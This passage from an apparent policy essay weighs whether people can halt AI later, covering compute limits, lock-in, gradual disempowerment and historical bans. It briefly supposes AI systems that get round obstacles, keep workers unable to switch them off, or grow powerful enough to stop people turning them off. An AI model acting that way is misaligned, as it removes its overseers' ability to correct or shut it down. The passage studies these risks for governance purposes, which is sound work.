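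The decision to build is the only one that comes before superintelligence exists. Swoboda and colleagues find it the most promising, but they point out that it works only if people can tell when they are close to building something dangerous and can then cooperate to forbid it everywhere. Progress can come in sudden jumps, and AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict. Tools for looking inside a model can also produce plausible but misleading explanations. Experts would therefore find it hard to agree that a new model was too dangerous, and a company under competitive pressure would have reason to play the danger down.

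As evidence on cooperation, Swoboda and colleagues cite the open letter of March 2023 in which the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. No leading laboratory did. The researchers infer that companies which would not pause when AI earned little are unlikely to pause when it earns a great deal. The letter was a weak test, though, because the pause was voluntary and many of the rival laboratories doubted the danger. A government order backed by clear evidence could turn out differently. Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works for the institute that published the letter.

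The objections to the later checkpoints rest largely on how Swoboda and colleagues define a superintelligence, as an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain, including planning and persuasion. Such a system could probably get around most obstacles, but the first dangerous system might be much weaker in some domains. An AI that is brilliant at breaking into computers but clumsy at deceiving people might well leave enough traces for someone to catch it. Their point about power grids, however, describes lock-in, which doesn't require a superintelligence.

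Richards and co-authors' point about dependence is also weaker than it looks, because a system that needs workers in its power stations has a reason to keep them alive and working, but no reason to leave them free to switch it off.

The formal version also reveals a gap between its third premise and its conclusion, because people can have an opportunity to intervene and still fail. Critics and defenders of early action agree that checkpoints exist, and Swoboda and colleagues note that the Future of Life Institute's letter was itself an attempt to use one. The two sides disagree about how likely people are to succeed at each checkpoint.

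Schmidt has changed his mind about that. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, though mainly because people might misuse it. In December 2024 he said that people should consider switching AI off once it can improve itself, and should make sure it cannot stop them. "In theory, we better have somebody with the hand on the plug," he said, as Fortune (2024) reported. *Eric Schmidt on recursive self-improvement* quotes a Harvard talk in which he gave the same threshold: "As long as the system isn't busy learning on its own, you're okay." Schmidt still relies on people switching AI off, but he no longer assumes that someone will be ready to do it in time. Pinker remains a sceptic, according to a November 2026 essay by the philosopher Dan Williams.

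### Danger that arises in use

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most developed case for waiting. They call AI a "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. Their core claim, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), is that a long chain of causes and effects separates a new capability from its effect on society, and that the benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. They argue that individuals, organisations and governments can therefore intervene at many points along the chain, and need not worry so much about how fast capabilities grow.

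Narayanan and Kapoor expect delay because a new technology has to pass through invention, innovation, adoption and diffusion. In slides on their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan gives large language models as an example of invention, AI code editors as innovation, and individuals making simple apps with those editors as early adoption. Diffusion would bring software tailored to each person, once people had adapted to the possibility. Progress is slow at every stage because researchers crowd around the same few ideas, products have to become reliable as well as capable, and users have to learn how to work with them. Organisations, laws and social norms then have to change, as factories did when they switched from steam to electricity.

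Slow adoption can also hold back innovation. An AI that has learned what it can from the internet has to learn the rest from practice, and it gets practice only where people deploy it. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. The slides also cite an early estimate that about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. So a count of users can greatly overstate how much the economy uses AI.

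Narayanan's best example is radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would obviously outperform them within five years. Forecasters still expect employment in radiology to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that this may be because a job is more than a bundle of tasks, and he doesn't point to anything radiologists do better than AI. If he is right, even a correct forecast of what AI can do may be a poor guide to what happens when hospitals start using it.

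These are good reasons to expect slow effects on employment but much weaker reasons to expect slow effects of every kind, as Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026). They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of the labour market but thought that AI's dangers justified extraordinary regulation. An attacker, they wrote, does not have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. A criminal can use a capable model the day he gets it. Their confidence about misuse depends instead on whether defenders gain as much from AI as attackers do, and on how well society prepares.

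The gap is wider for a company that uses an unreleased model in its own research. It doesn't have to win over customers, train a new profession or get a hospital regulator's approval. Most of the delays in Narayanan's sequence protect the public from a product and have little effect on what a developer does internally.

### Resilience and the cost of restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend that, while society waits, it build resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it, wherever the harm comes from. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they sort the measures into four kinds: those that protect democratic institutions, those that build the technical skills any defence would need, those that would help however AI develops, and those that make sense only if people keep control of it.

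Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is computer security. Worms that spread across the early internet caused billions of dollars in damage, and for a while teenagers could knock major shopping sites offline. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving their browsers and operating systems, and releasing repairs faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers. Automated tools have long been better than unaided people at finding flaws, and they are used mostly for defense even though anyone can download them. For biological weapons, Kapoor and Narayanan propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, since an attacker who has learned from an AI how to make a weapon still has to make it.

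They oppose the alternative, nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI in few hands. Nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was enforceable, up to a point, because a bomb needs enriched uranium. They see no comparable bottleneck for AI. The techniques are well known, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best. To keep dangerous abilities out of circulation, a government would have to license models, restrict open ones and perhaps control what researchers may publish. If it relied on these controls alone and they failed, the shock would be more sudden because nobody would have built other defences.

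They also fear that such controls would concentrate power in a few companies and in government, and would outlast the danger that justified them. Their own historical examples give mixed support for the idea that controls last. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. But the surveillance powers that grew in response to terrorism with dynamite lasted.

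Kapoor and Narayanan accept milder measures. They regard chip export controls as a modest intervention and think evaluating models before release could give defenders time to prepare. They also admit that the American government has so far done little of the work resilience requires. This is a serious problem for a strategy of responding later, because a government that cannot fund better defences for hospitals in a quiet year may not do better in an emergency.

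A delay of a few months can matter. In the earlier model's scenario where each doubling of AI capability takes half as long as the last, the response came only six weeks too late. A restriction that delayed development by three months would have changed the outcome if people had used that time to prepare.

### The exception for self-improving AI

Narayanan defended the framework in a July 2026 keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement as an example of such a discontinuity. He took that possibility seriously but was not "particularly losing sleep over it". He argued that no milestone a company might reach in its laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work, although jobs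 would eventually become radically different.

Ten months earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that their thesis held even for hypothetical developments such as self-improving AI. They reasoned that many limits on an AI's power lie outside it, so it could not remove them by redesigning itself. If an AI became twice as good at chemistry, a drug it designed would still have to go through a clinical trial. The two statements are compatible if self-improvement does not cause a discontinuity, but in the keynote Narayanan allowed more openly for the possibility that it does. He also said that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and AI research, so AI researchers had to work out how to adapt before lawyers or journalists did.

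A discontinuity of this kind would start in a company's research, before deployment, but the framework focuses mostly on deployment. A government that followed the framework would need some way to know that this exception had begun to apply. Narayanan's reassurance about jobs doesn't provide one, since people could keep their jobs for years after they had lost the power to stop AI.

Critics dispute the framework on several grounds, including how quickly AI will be adopted. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, describes this disagreement as a "diffusion crux". Those who expect rapid change point out that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. They argue that a sufficiently capable AI could adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that slow its own adoption. In that case, the history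 of electricity would be a poor guide, because electric motors could not help factory owners reorganise their factories. Others reply that getting approvals, settling liability and building infrastructure take time however capable the AI is. This reply is most convincing where the law requires a human decision and least convincing for work that a company can do entirely with software.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but objects that they infer too much from that forecast. Adoption is slow because of how institutions work, which does not show that the technology resembles earlier ones. Her argument also implies that an abnormal technology need not arrive suddenly, since gradual change can still lead to something unprecedented.

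Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, broadly shares the sceptics' outlook but thinks their best arguments show at most that AI will improve itself more slowly, and change the world more gradually, than the alarmed camp expects. He finds none of these arguments decisive, and thinks they do not show that the alarmed camp is wrong about where AI is heading. He notes that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI only a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and that AI achieved one in July 2025.

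People seem to have predicted AI's social effects less accurately than its capabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a scenario for the years to 2026 that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. They found his predictions about the technology "eerily accurate", but he conceded to one of them that his predictions about its social effects had mostly not even pointed in the right direction. Many people also expected AI to manipulate elections, which it largely did not, while few expected chatbots to encourage delusions in some users. If people can foresee capabilities better than harms, early action may restrict the wrong thing, and waiting is useful because it shows them what the harm is. But the same record also weakens any confidence that AI will lack a particular ability for long.

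### When waiting is worth it

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these disagreements relate to each other. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the danger is real, in which case it would cause a loss of 1,000, in any unit. Acting now reliably prevents that loss, but causes a loss of 20 whether or not the danger is real.

Suppose instead that people wait, and then find out whether the danger is real. In 95 cases out of 100 it is not, and they pay nothing. In the other five they act late, which also costs 20 but works only with chance *q*. If late action fails, they lose the 1,000 as well. The expected cost of waiting is

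0.05 × (20 + 1,000 × (1 − *q*)) = 51 − 50*q*.

Acting now is better when 20 is less than 51 − 50*q*, or when *q* is below 0.62. The expected loss from waiting is 6 if *q* is 0.9, but 36 if *q* is 0.3, nearly twice the loss from acting now. Two people who agree that the danger has a 5% chance of being real can therefore both reason correctly and still disagree about whether to wait, because they assign different values to *q*.

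The break-even point also moves with the probability of danger.

| Chance that the danger is real | Acting now is better if *q* is below |
|---|---|
| 1% | Never better |
| 5% | 0.62 |
| 10% | 0.82 |
| 20% | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.98 |

On Ng's estimate of one chance in 10 million, waiting is the right choice at any value of *q*, so his case does not depend on checkpoints. Narayanan and Kapoor have not put probabilities on their predictions, and their case depends mainly on *q* being high. People who expect an early point of no return think *q* is low. In September 2026 a group of AI pioneers warned that the "window for action may close" once AI begins improving itself (Olson, 2026).

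The value of *q* depends heavily on how the checkpoints relate to one another. If people get five independent chances to stop a dangerous AI, each with a 40% chance of success, they have about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Richards and co-authors describe this case. But if success requires people to notice the danger, agree on a response and carry it out in time, and they have a two-thirds chance of managing each step, *q* is only about 0.3. Extra checkpoints also add little if the same mistake would cause people to fail at all of them. For example, a government that fails to recognise a dangerous model when a company builds it may fail again when the company releases it.

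The calculation favors waiting in one respect, by assuming that people always learn the truth before it is too late to act. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has proposed warning signs, but if people miss or dispute them, *q* has to include that failure too.

The calculation favors early action in two other respects. People who act now might restrict the wrong thing, in which case they give up 20 and still suffer the loss. With these numbers, early action is better only if its chance of working exceeds that of late action by more than 38 percentage points. Early restraint could also do lasting damage, through delayed medicines or government powers that nobody later gives up. If that damage is worth another 20, acting now means giving up 40 and is better only when *q* is below 0.22. If the damage is worth 31 or more, acting now is never better, even if late action is certain to fail.

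People can also prepare to halt AI without halting it yet. Suppose preparation, such as agreeing who may order a halt and checking that the order would work, causes a loss of 2 and raises *q* from 0.3 to 0.9. The expected loss is then 2 + 6 = 8, compared with 20 for acting now and 36 for waiting unprepared. Nobody knows whether real preparation would cause so small a loss or raise *q* so much. But AI development would continue while people prepared, which would avoid most of the damage that Narayanan and Kapoor fear from early restrictions.

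## How spread and dependence take away the power to stop

Whether it makes sense to wait depends on *q*, the chance that people who act late still succeed, which can fall while they wait. As a technology spreads, people build their work and habits around it, and each year of use can make it harder to give up. In 1980 David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, explained why people tend to become dependent on a technology before anyone knows whether they should give it up.

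### The dilemma of control

In *The Social Control of Technology*, Collingridge argued that people rarely have the knowledge to control a technology and the power to control it at the same time. While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but has too little evidence of harm to justify doing so. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," Collingridge wrote, in a passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). By the time there is enough evidence, the economy depends on the technology, and changing it is slow and costly.

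Both sides of the dispute over AI face this dilemma. People who act early may restrict the wrong thing, while those who wait for deployment learn more but lose some of their control.

Part of the difficulty of stopping a technology late is political. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, describes how groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct attempts to control it. A government that wanted to remove AI from offices would have to find a replacement and also overcome opposition from the companies, investors and workers who benefit from AI.

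Collingridge thought control was still possible. Genus and Stirling explain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that he wanted people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. He called the expense of correcting a mistaken decision the "control cost". He expected this cost to be high for large, capital-intensive technologies with long lead times and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power. He thought systems made of many small units would leave people more options.

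AI has features of both kinds. A company can swap one model for another fairly easily, but the data centres that train new models are very large, expensive and specialised. Collingridge also described a "hedging circle" in energy planning, in which planners build for a generous forecast of demand, consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand rises to meet the forecast. Companies that build data centres for the AI use they expect could produce the same effect.

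The dilemma describes a tendency that governments have sometimes overcome. They phased out leaded petrol and CFCs, for example, after both had spread around the world. A late change can be expensive but still possible, so it matters how quickly the expense grows.

### How a lead feeds itself

The economist W. Brian Arthur built a model in which the expense of switching to another technology grows with every new user. He wrote it up in 1983, and four leading journals turned it down over six years, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*. The *Economic Journal* published it in 1989 as *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*.

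In the early version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an outdated one. Users arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses a technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter makes a technology more valuable to the next user, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

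Suppose that a user prefers B by 10 units and that each adopter adds 0.5 to a technology's value. If *a* people have adopted A and *b* people have adopted B, this user will choose A when

0.5 × (*a* − *b*) > 10, which means *a* − *b* > 20.

Until A's lead reaches 21, everyone follows their own taste, and the lead rises and falls at random. From then on, even users who prefer B choose A, so B gets no more new users. If the other half of the users prefer A just as strongly, B could win the market in the same way. By the standard theory of random walks, it takes an average of 441 adopters (21 squared) for one technology to gain a lead of 21, and which one does is a matter of chance.

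Now suppose that A has won and the government pays newcomers to choose B instead.

| A's lead | Payment needed to win a user who prefers B | Payment needed to win a user who prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | More than 0.5 | More than 20.5 |
| 41 | More than 10.5 | More than 30.5 |
| 121 | More than 50.5 | More than 70.5 |

If the government pays only enough to win the users who prefer B, half the newcomers choose each technology, and on average A's lead stays the same. To shrink the lead, the government must also win over people who prefer A. Just after the market tips, a payment of slightly more than half a unit per user can stop the lead from growing. A hundred adopters later, this takes more than 50 units per user.

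Arthur concluded that small subsidies could not bring back the losing technology, but that a large one could switch the whole market to it and drive out the winner. In this model, a determined government could therefore still pay to escape lock-in, though it would have to pay more the longer it waited.

His example of the QWERTY keyboard shows how ordinary the process can be. In 1873 Christopher Sholes arranged the letters to stop his machine's typing bars from jamming. Employers bought the machines, typists learned the layout and teachers taught it. Later machines did not have this problem, but by then no employer, typist or teacher could change the standard alone. An office's dependence on AI would similarly rest on purchases, habits and training that different people control.

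Lock-in does not always occur. In Arthur's model, two technologies can share a market if the gains from further adoption run out, or if wider use makes them more expensive to run. AI probably has some features that favor lock-in and some that work against it. Developers learn from their users and other companies build products around popular models, which strengthens the leaders. But wider use also increases competition for chips and electricity, which can raise running costs.

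A sceptical account of lock-in theory on FindLaw reserves the term "lock-in" for cases where people know of a better alternative and could switch without great expense. By that standard, a hospital that keeps a useful AI system because retraining its staff would be expensive is making a sensible choice and is not locked in. This is a fair objection to calling every entrenched technology a market failure, but the expense of switching still makes AI difficult to stop, whether or not the original choice was a mistake.

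### When institutions no longer need people

Users in Arthur's model decide only for themselves, but a government can ban a technology no matter how many people have adopted it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that the spread of AI could weaken this last resort too, by giving governments less reason to do what their citizens want.

Kulveit and colleagues think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mainly because these institutions cannot run without people. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Businesses therefore need people as workers and customers. States need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A state that relies on oil revenue has less need to listen to its citizens,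 and Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar where a state relies on taxes from AI companies.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human communities.

Ordinary people can apply pressure to stop AI mostly when somebody needs their work. A strike works if the employer cannot easily replace the strikers. A soldier's refusal to fire on a crowd matters if the army has no machine that will do it. AI that takes over such work weakens these forms of pressure even if it never disobeys an order.

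Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition would work against people who notice this and try to resist. A company that keeps close human oversight may lose business to one that doesn't, and the winner can spend its profits on influencing politicians and public opinion. Remedies can also move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, people no longer need wages, but they now rely on the government for money, and it no longer depends on their work.

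The change might not look like a disaster while it was happening. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people grow richer, crime falls and public services improve while human influence over decisions shrinks. In the extreme version, absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get food, land or energy because AI systems outcompete them for resources. Ordinary statistics might not reveal the milder version, so Kulveit and colleagues propose new ones, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

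Tom Davidson, a researcher on AI risk, finds the economic part of this argument unconvincing. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he accepts that people may stop earning wages but points out that some of them will still own the companies, land and machines. All income would then go to those owners, unless AI systems earn wages, which governments could tax. He expects power to become concentrated in a few people rather than pass to AI systems.

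Davidson also finds it hard to see how those few would then lose power themselves. If AI reliably did what its users wanted, the heads of governments and AI companies could have truthful AI advisers, far more capable than themselves, who would warn them. A few dozen people could probably agree on a response. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals.

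Defenders of the argument reply that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it, and that someone who lives entirely on investments and loses them has no wage to fall back on, as a worker would. The defenders add that people can keep formal power after losing real power. The British tax authority still collects money in the king's name, though he has little say in how the government spends it. The example has a weakness, since English kings lost their power through a civil war, an execution and the overthrow of another king, which looks more like a takeover than a gradual drift.

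Davidson is probably right that the argument doesn't show that every human would lose power. But his own forecast is still bad for most people who might want to stop AI. If only a few owners and officials could still stop it, the public would already have passed its own point of no return and would have to rely on those few to act against the source of their wealth.

He also suggests leaving the problem until later, because a gradual process gives people time to understand it, and they could use AI to help. People would know more by then, which is one side of Collingridge's dilemma, but they might have less of the economic leverage they need to act on what they know.

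Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios treat people as onlookers. He says they include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that restrains it. He argues that disruptive technologies have repeatedly provoked organised resistance, as when English textile workers smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812. Protesters have already gone on hunger strike over AI, and writers' unions have struck for rules on its use. Jedlička thinks that people whose livelihoods depend on AI and people it has displaced could form two hostile blocs, unless measures such as redistribution soften the losses. He also doubts that disempowerment would be uniform, because the United States, China and the European Union regulate AI so differently.

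This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose power smoothly. It is a weaker reason to expect resistance to succeed, because Jedlička himself notes that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Many of the workers AI might displace are skilled professionals who can organise well, but a strike gives them the most leverage before an employer can do without them.

Handing work to AI does not by itself remove the power to stop. Davidson thinks refusing to delegate to trustworthy, more capable AI could be a serious mistake. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that delegation alone isn't permanent disempowerment if people keep the right to decide and have replacements available and institutions that can change the arrangement. This suggests testing whether people could still do the work if they switched the AI off.

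### Losing the skill to work without AI

Some early evidence on that comes from Poland, where four medical centres introduced AI that helps doctors spot growths during a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) examined in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* what happened when the same doctors worked without it.

The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. They measured how often doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors found one in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) before AI was introduced and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

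The fall was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), so chance alone is unlikely to explain it, though the true fall could be small. After the researchers adjusted for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were still about 31% lower once doctors had worked with AI.

Other causes are possible because the study did not assign doctors or patients at random. The patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods, or detection may have changed with the season. The study also covered only one country and, as The Decoder notes, one AI system and very experienced doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of lost skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, a report of a Norwegian trial, also describes the evidence as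 scarce and adds that recent studies in ordinary practice have questioned how much the AI improves detection.

If the Polish result is real, dependence can begin within months, even among experts. But these doctors still found most of what they had found before. If a hospital switched off its AI, its service would get worse for a time but wouldn't collapse. Regular practice without AI, which experts quoted by The Decoder recommend, might prevent much of the loss. The study doesn't show whether skill returns after doctors stop using AI, which would matter a great deal to anyone planning to withdraw it.

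A profession could lose its skill more permanently if it stopped training newcomers. Kulveit and colleagues call it anticipatory disinvestment when people stop investing in a human skill because they expect AI to replace it. This can make people dependent on AI before it works. If hospitals had followed Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists, they would now have a shortage of them, however good the software is.

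### What governments could lose

A government could halt the development of more capable AI without taking existing systems away from hospitals or offices. Barnett (2026) considers this kind of halt in *The Closing Window* and asks which events would leave governments unable to restrain AI if they later wanted to. He works at MIRI, the institute that campaigns for an international halt.

His answer assumes that governments would forbid any training run above a set amount of computation. They would move all large clusters of AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and would track new chips from the factory. They would also restrict research that made powerful AI cheaper to train or let developers spread a training run across many small sites. Each country would let its rivals verify that it was complying.

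People could keep using existing models, which would make restraint easier for everyone who depended on them. Barnett permits this because he does not consider those models "catastrophically dangerous". He defines that term broadly to include a model that could cause a catastrophe, one that could substantially help to build such a model, and any model that someone could modify to do either.

He describes fifteen ways in which governments could lose control, in four groups, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

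| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers evade the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | None |
| Training thresholds | None | Developers learn to train across scattered sites; research restrictions fail | Algorithms keep getting more efficient; new methods need far less computation |
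| Dangerous models | None | None | Someone develops a dangerous model, releases it, or releases one that can run without people |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody enforces the rules | Society comes to depend on AI; power shifts between countries | None |

Every item in the last column involves knowledge or software, which people can copy but cannot reliably take back. Social dependence is rated only "difficult" to reverse. On these ratings, the capability transition is more likely than the adoption transition to produce a permanent loss of control, although the two can reinforce each other. For example, a society that relies on AI may be less willing to forbid the research that makes it cheaper to build.

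Barnett wants governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because restricting training is much easier than restricting the model's use afterwards. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, and a government can find a facility of that size. Once trained, it can run on a cluster of a few chips. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

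Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem. Training normally leaves many copies of the model on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. A company could destroy them all and still be unable to prove it to a foreign government. Barnett therefore places the decisive loss of the power to stop at training, possibly before anyone outside the company knows that the model exists. This is a serious objection to waiting until deployment to intervene.

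More efficient algorithms make the limit on training weaker every year. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose a model needs 100,000 chips to train today, and the type of chip and the length of the run stay the same. At the slow rate, developers could train an equally capable model on 1,000 chips a little over four years from now, and at the fast rate, in under 14 months. The range is too wide to plan around, but even at the slow rate, no fixed limit would last long unless governments also slowed research on algorithms.

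### How far to trust the closing window

Barnett's conclusions depend on chips being the right thing to control. Narayanan and Kapoor saw no bottleneck for AI comparable to enriched uranium, but Barnett points out that a handful of factories make nearly all high-end AI chips. Both can be right, because chips may be a bottleneck for training the next leading model but not for copying the last one.

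If chips proved a poor means of control, the table would describe the loss of a power governments never really had. They might still have other means, such as legal liability or required safety reports. Barnett says that his measures are less useful to governments willing to accept much less certainty, and therefore less safety. His window is the period in which a strict, verified, worldwide halt remains practical, and weaker forms of control could outlast it.

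His reasoning deserves checking because his employer, MIRI, wants a halt, and he judges each event by how much it would interfere with one. The ratings are his own judgments, without probabilities or measurements behind them. His text is also more pessimistic than his table in one place, where he writes that the spread of AI hardware might be effectively irreversible. But several of his findings are inconvenient for a campaigner who wants to create alarm. He rates four of the fifteen losses as reversible, including the political influence of AI companies.

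His plan lets people keep using existing models because it assumes that none is dangerous, which may be too optimistic. By his own definition, a model is dangerous if it can substantially help to build a dangerous successor, and AI now does a growing share of AI research. If a current model meets that definition, governments would have to monitor its use as well as the training of new models, which he thinks may be prohibitively difficult.

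Barnett admits that none of his pathways has a clear point of no return. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous AI development by itself. He writes that "we may only know once we have passed a threshold."

This uncertainty doesn't show whether the threshold is near or far, but it is a reason not to wait until just before the threshold to act. Barnett recommends acting early, but the steps he proposes are much less drastic than a halt. He wants governments to track AI chips, keep chip production concentrated, develop ways to monitor computing, require companies to report what their models can do, and start talks between the United States and China. If these steps are as cheap as he believes, a person could support them while thinking that a halt will probably never be necessary.

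Barnett prefers a few large data centres because inspectors can find them, whereas Collingridge preferred many small units because people can correct mistakes in them more easily. A concentrated industry is easier to halt, but it may be harder to steer in the meantime because its few owners have more money and political influence. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that kind of concentration.

### Hard and soft points of no return

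Some people who write about AI risk distinguish between a hard and a soft point of no return. The hard one comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to stop people from turning them off. The soft one comes when people no longer want to turn them off, because AI is too closely tied to the economy, the armed forces, relations between countries or their own relationships. Supporters of the distinction argue that the soft point will probably come first and be about as difficult to undo as the hard one.

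Users have already shown this attachment on a small scale by protesting when companies withdrew a favourite model. But wanting to keep one chatbot is very different from being unwilling to stop AI under any circumstances.

The main objection to calling the soft point a point of "no return" is that political will can come back. If AI caused mass unemployment, voters could elect a government that promised to restrict it. The Chinese leadership could conclude that superintelligence threatened its rule and press other countries for a ban.

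Defenders answer that they mean more than a temporary lack of interest. The soft point arrives only when AI and its beneficiaries have so much influence over companies, governments and the media that no independent will to restrict AI can form. This is possible but would be very hard to recognise, because it would look much like an ordinary period in which most voters cared about other things. Barnett's ratings support the objectors, since he rates none of the political losses as almost impossible to reverse.

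Even so, restrictions may achieve less if political will returns late. Suppose a country loses interest in restricting AI for five years and then changes its mind. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would then take about 400. Even if the new government were as determined as one acting today, it would have to look for much smaller and more numerous sites, in other countries as well as its own.

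## Past technologies that were stopped before or after they spread

Governments have sometimes regained the will to restrict a technology decades after people came to depend on it. Two claims make an early deadline for stopping AI seem likely. One is that nobody can stop a technology once it is in common use, and the other, which Vinge argued, is that competition defeats every attempt at restraint. Both claims are absolute, so one clear counterexample from the past would refute either. It is harder to say how often restraint works, or whether it would work for AI.

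| Technology | First serious warning | Effective action | How entrenched | Substitute | Makers | Harm meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | Moratorium in 1974, safety rules in 1975 | A small research field | Safer experiments | A few laboratories | None known |
| Human reproductive cloning | 1971 | National bans from 1990 | Never in use | Other fertility treatments | None | None known |
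| Leaded petrol | 1922 | US cuts from 1975; worldwide end for road vehicles in 2021 | Almost all petrol by the 1970s | Alcohol blends, by 1921 | A handful | Over 9 million tonnes of lead released |
| CFCs | 1974 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Refrigerators, aerosols and foams worldwide | For some uses at first, later for nearly all | A few large chemical firms | Ozone loss over Antarctica until about the 2060s |
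| Asbestos | 1898 | UK ban in 1999; use continues in some countries | Over 100 products by about 1900 | For most uses by the 1970s | Companies in several countries, some in cartels | 250,000 to 400,000 deaths forecast in the EU over 35 years |
| Fossil fuels | 1965 | None sufficient so far | About 84% of the world's energy | For some uses | Thousands | More than 1°C of warming |

The warning dates are partly a matter of judgement. For fossil fuels, the date is 1965, when scientific advisers warned the US president about carbon dioxide. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had calculated the warming effect in 1896, but he thought warmer weather would be welcome.

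### Restraint before wide use

Recombinant DNA research joins genes from different organisms, for instance by putting genes from a tumour virus into gut bacteria. In 1973 some researchers in the field asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the dangers. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments and, as far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They ended the moratorium, matched the precautions for each kind of experiment to its estimated risk, and ruled out a few experiments for the time being.

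Berg's rivals could have used those seven months to get ahead of him, so competition does not always prevent restraint. But the pause was short, the field was small and funded largely by public grants, and everyone expected to resume. The danger also turned out to be smaller than scientists had feared, and the US government relaxed its rules within a few years. The moratorium is a good precedent for pausing briefly to work out safeguards, but a poor one for abandoning a technology.

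Human reproductive cloning is a better precedent for stopping a technology before it spreads. The biologist James Watson warned about it in 1971, and Germany outlawed it in 1990, before anyone had a working method. Scottish researchers produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many other countries banned human reproductive cloning after that, and nobody has shown that they have cloned a person.

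In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace points out that countries held back from cloning and genetically modifying people without explicitly coordinating, even though she thinks these practices would have made them more competitive. When a researcher in China edited the genes of babies, the authorities there imprisoned him.

The pressure to compete was probably weak, though. A government that cloned its best scientists would have to wait more than twenty years for results, and the clones might choose other careers. A company that trains a better AI model can sell it within months.

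### Withdrawal after wide use

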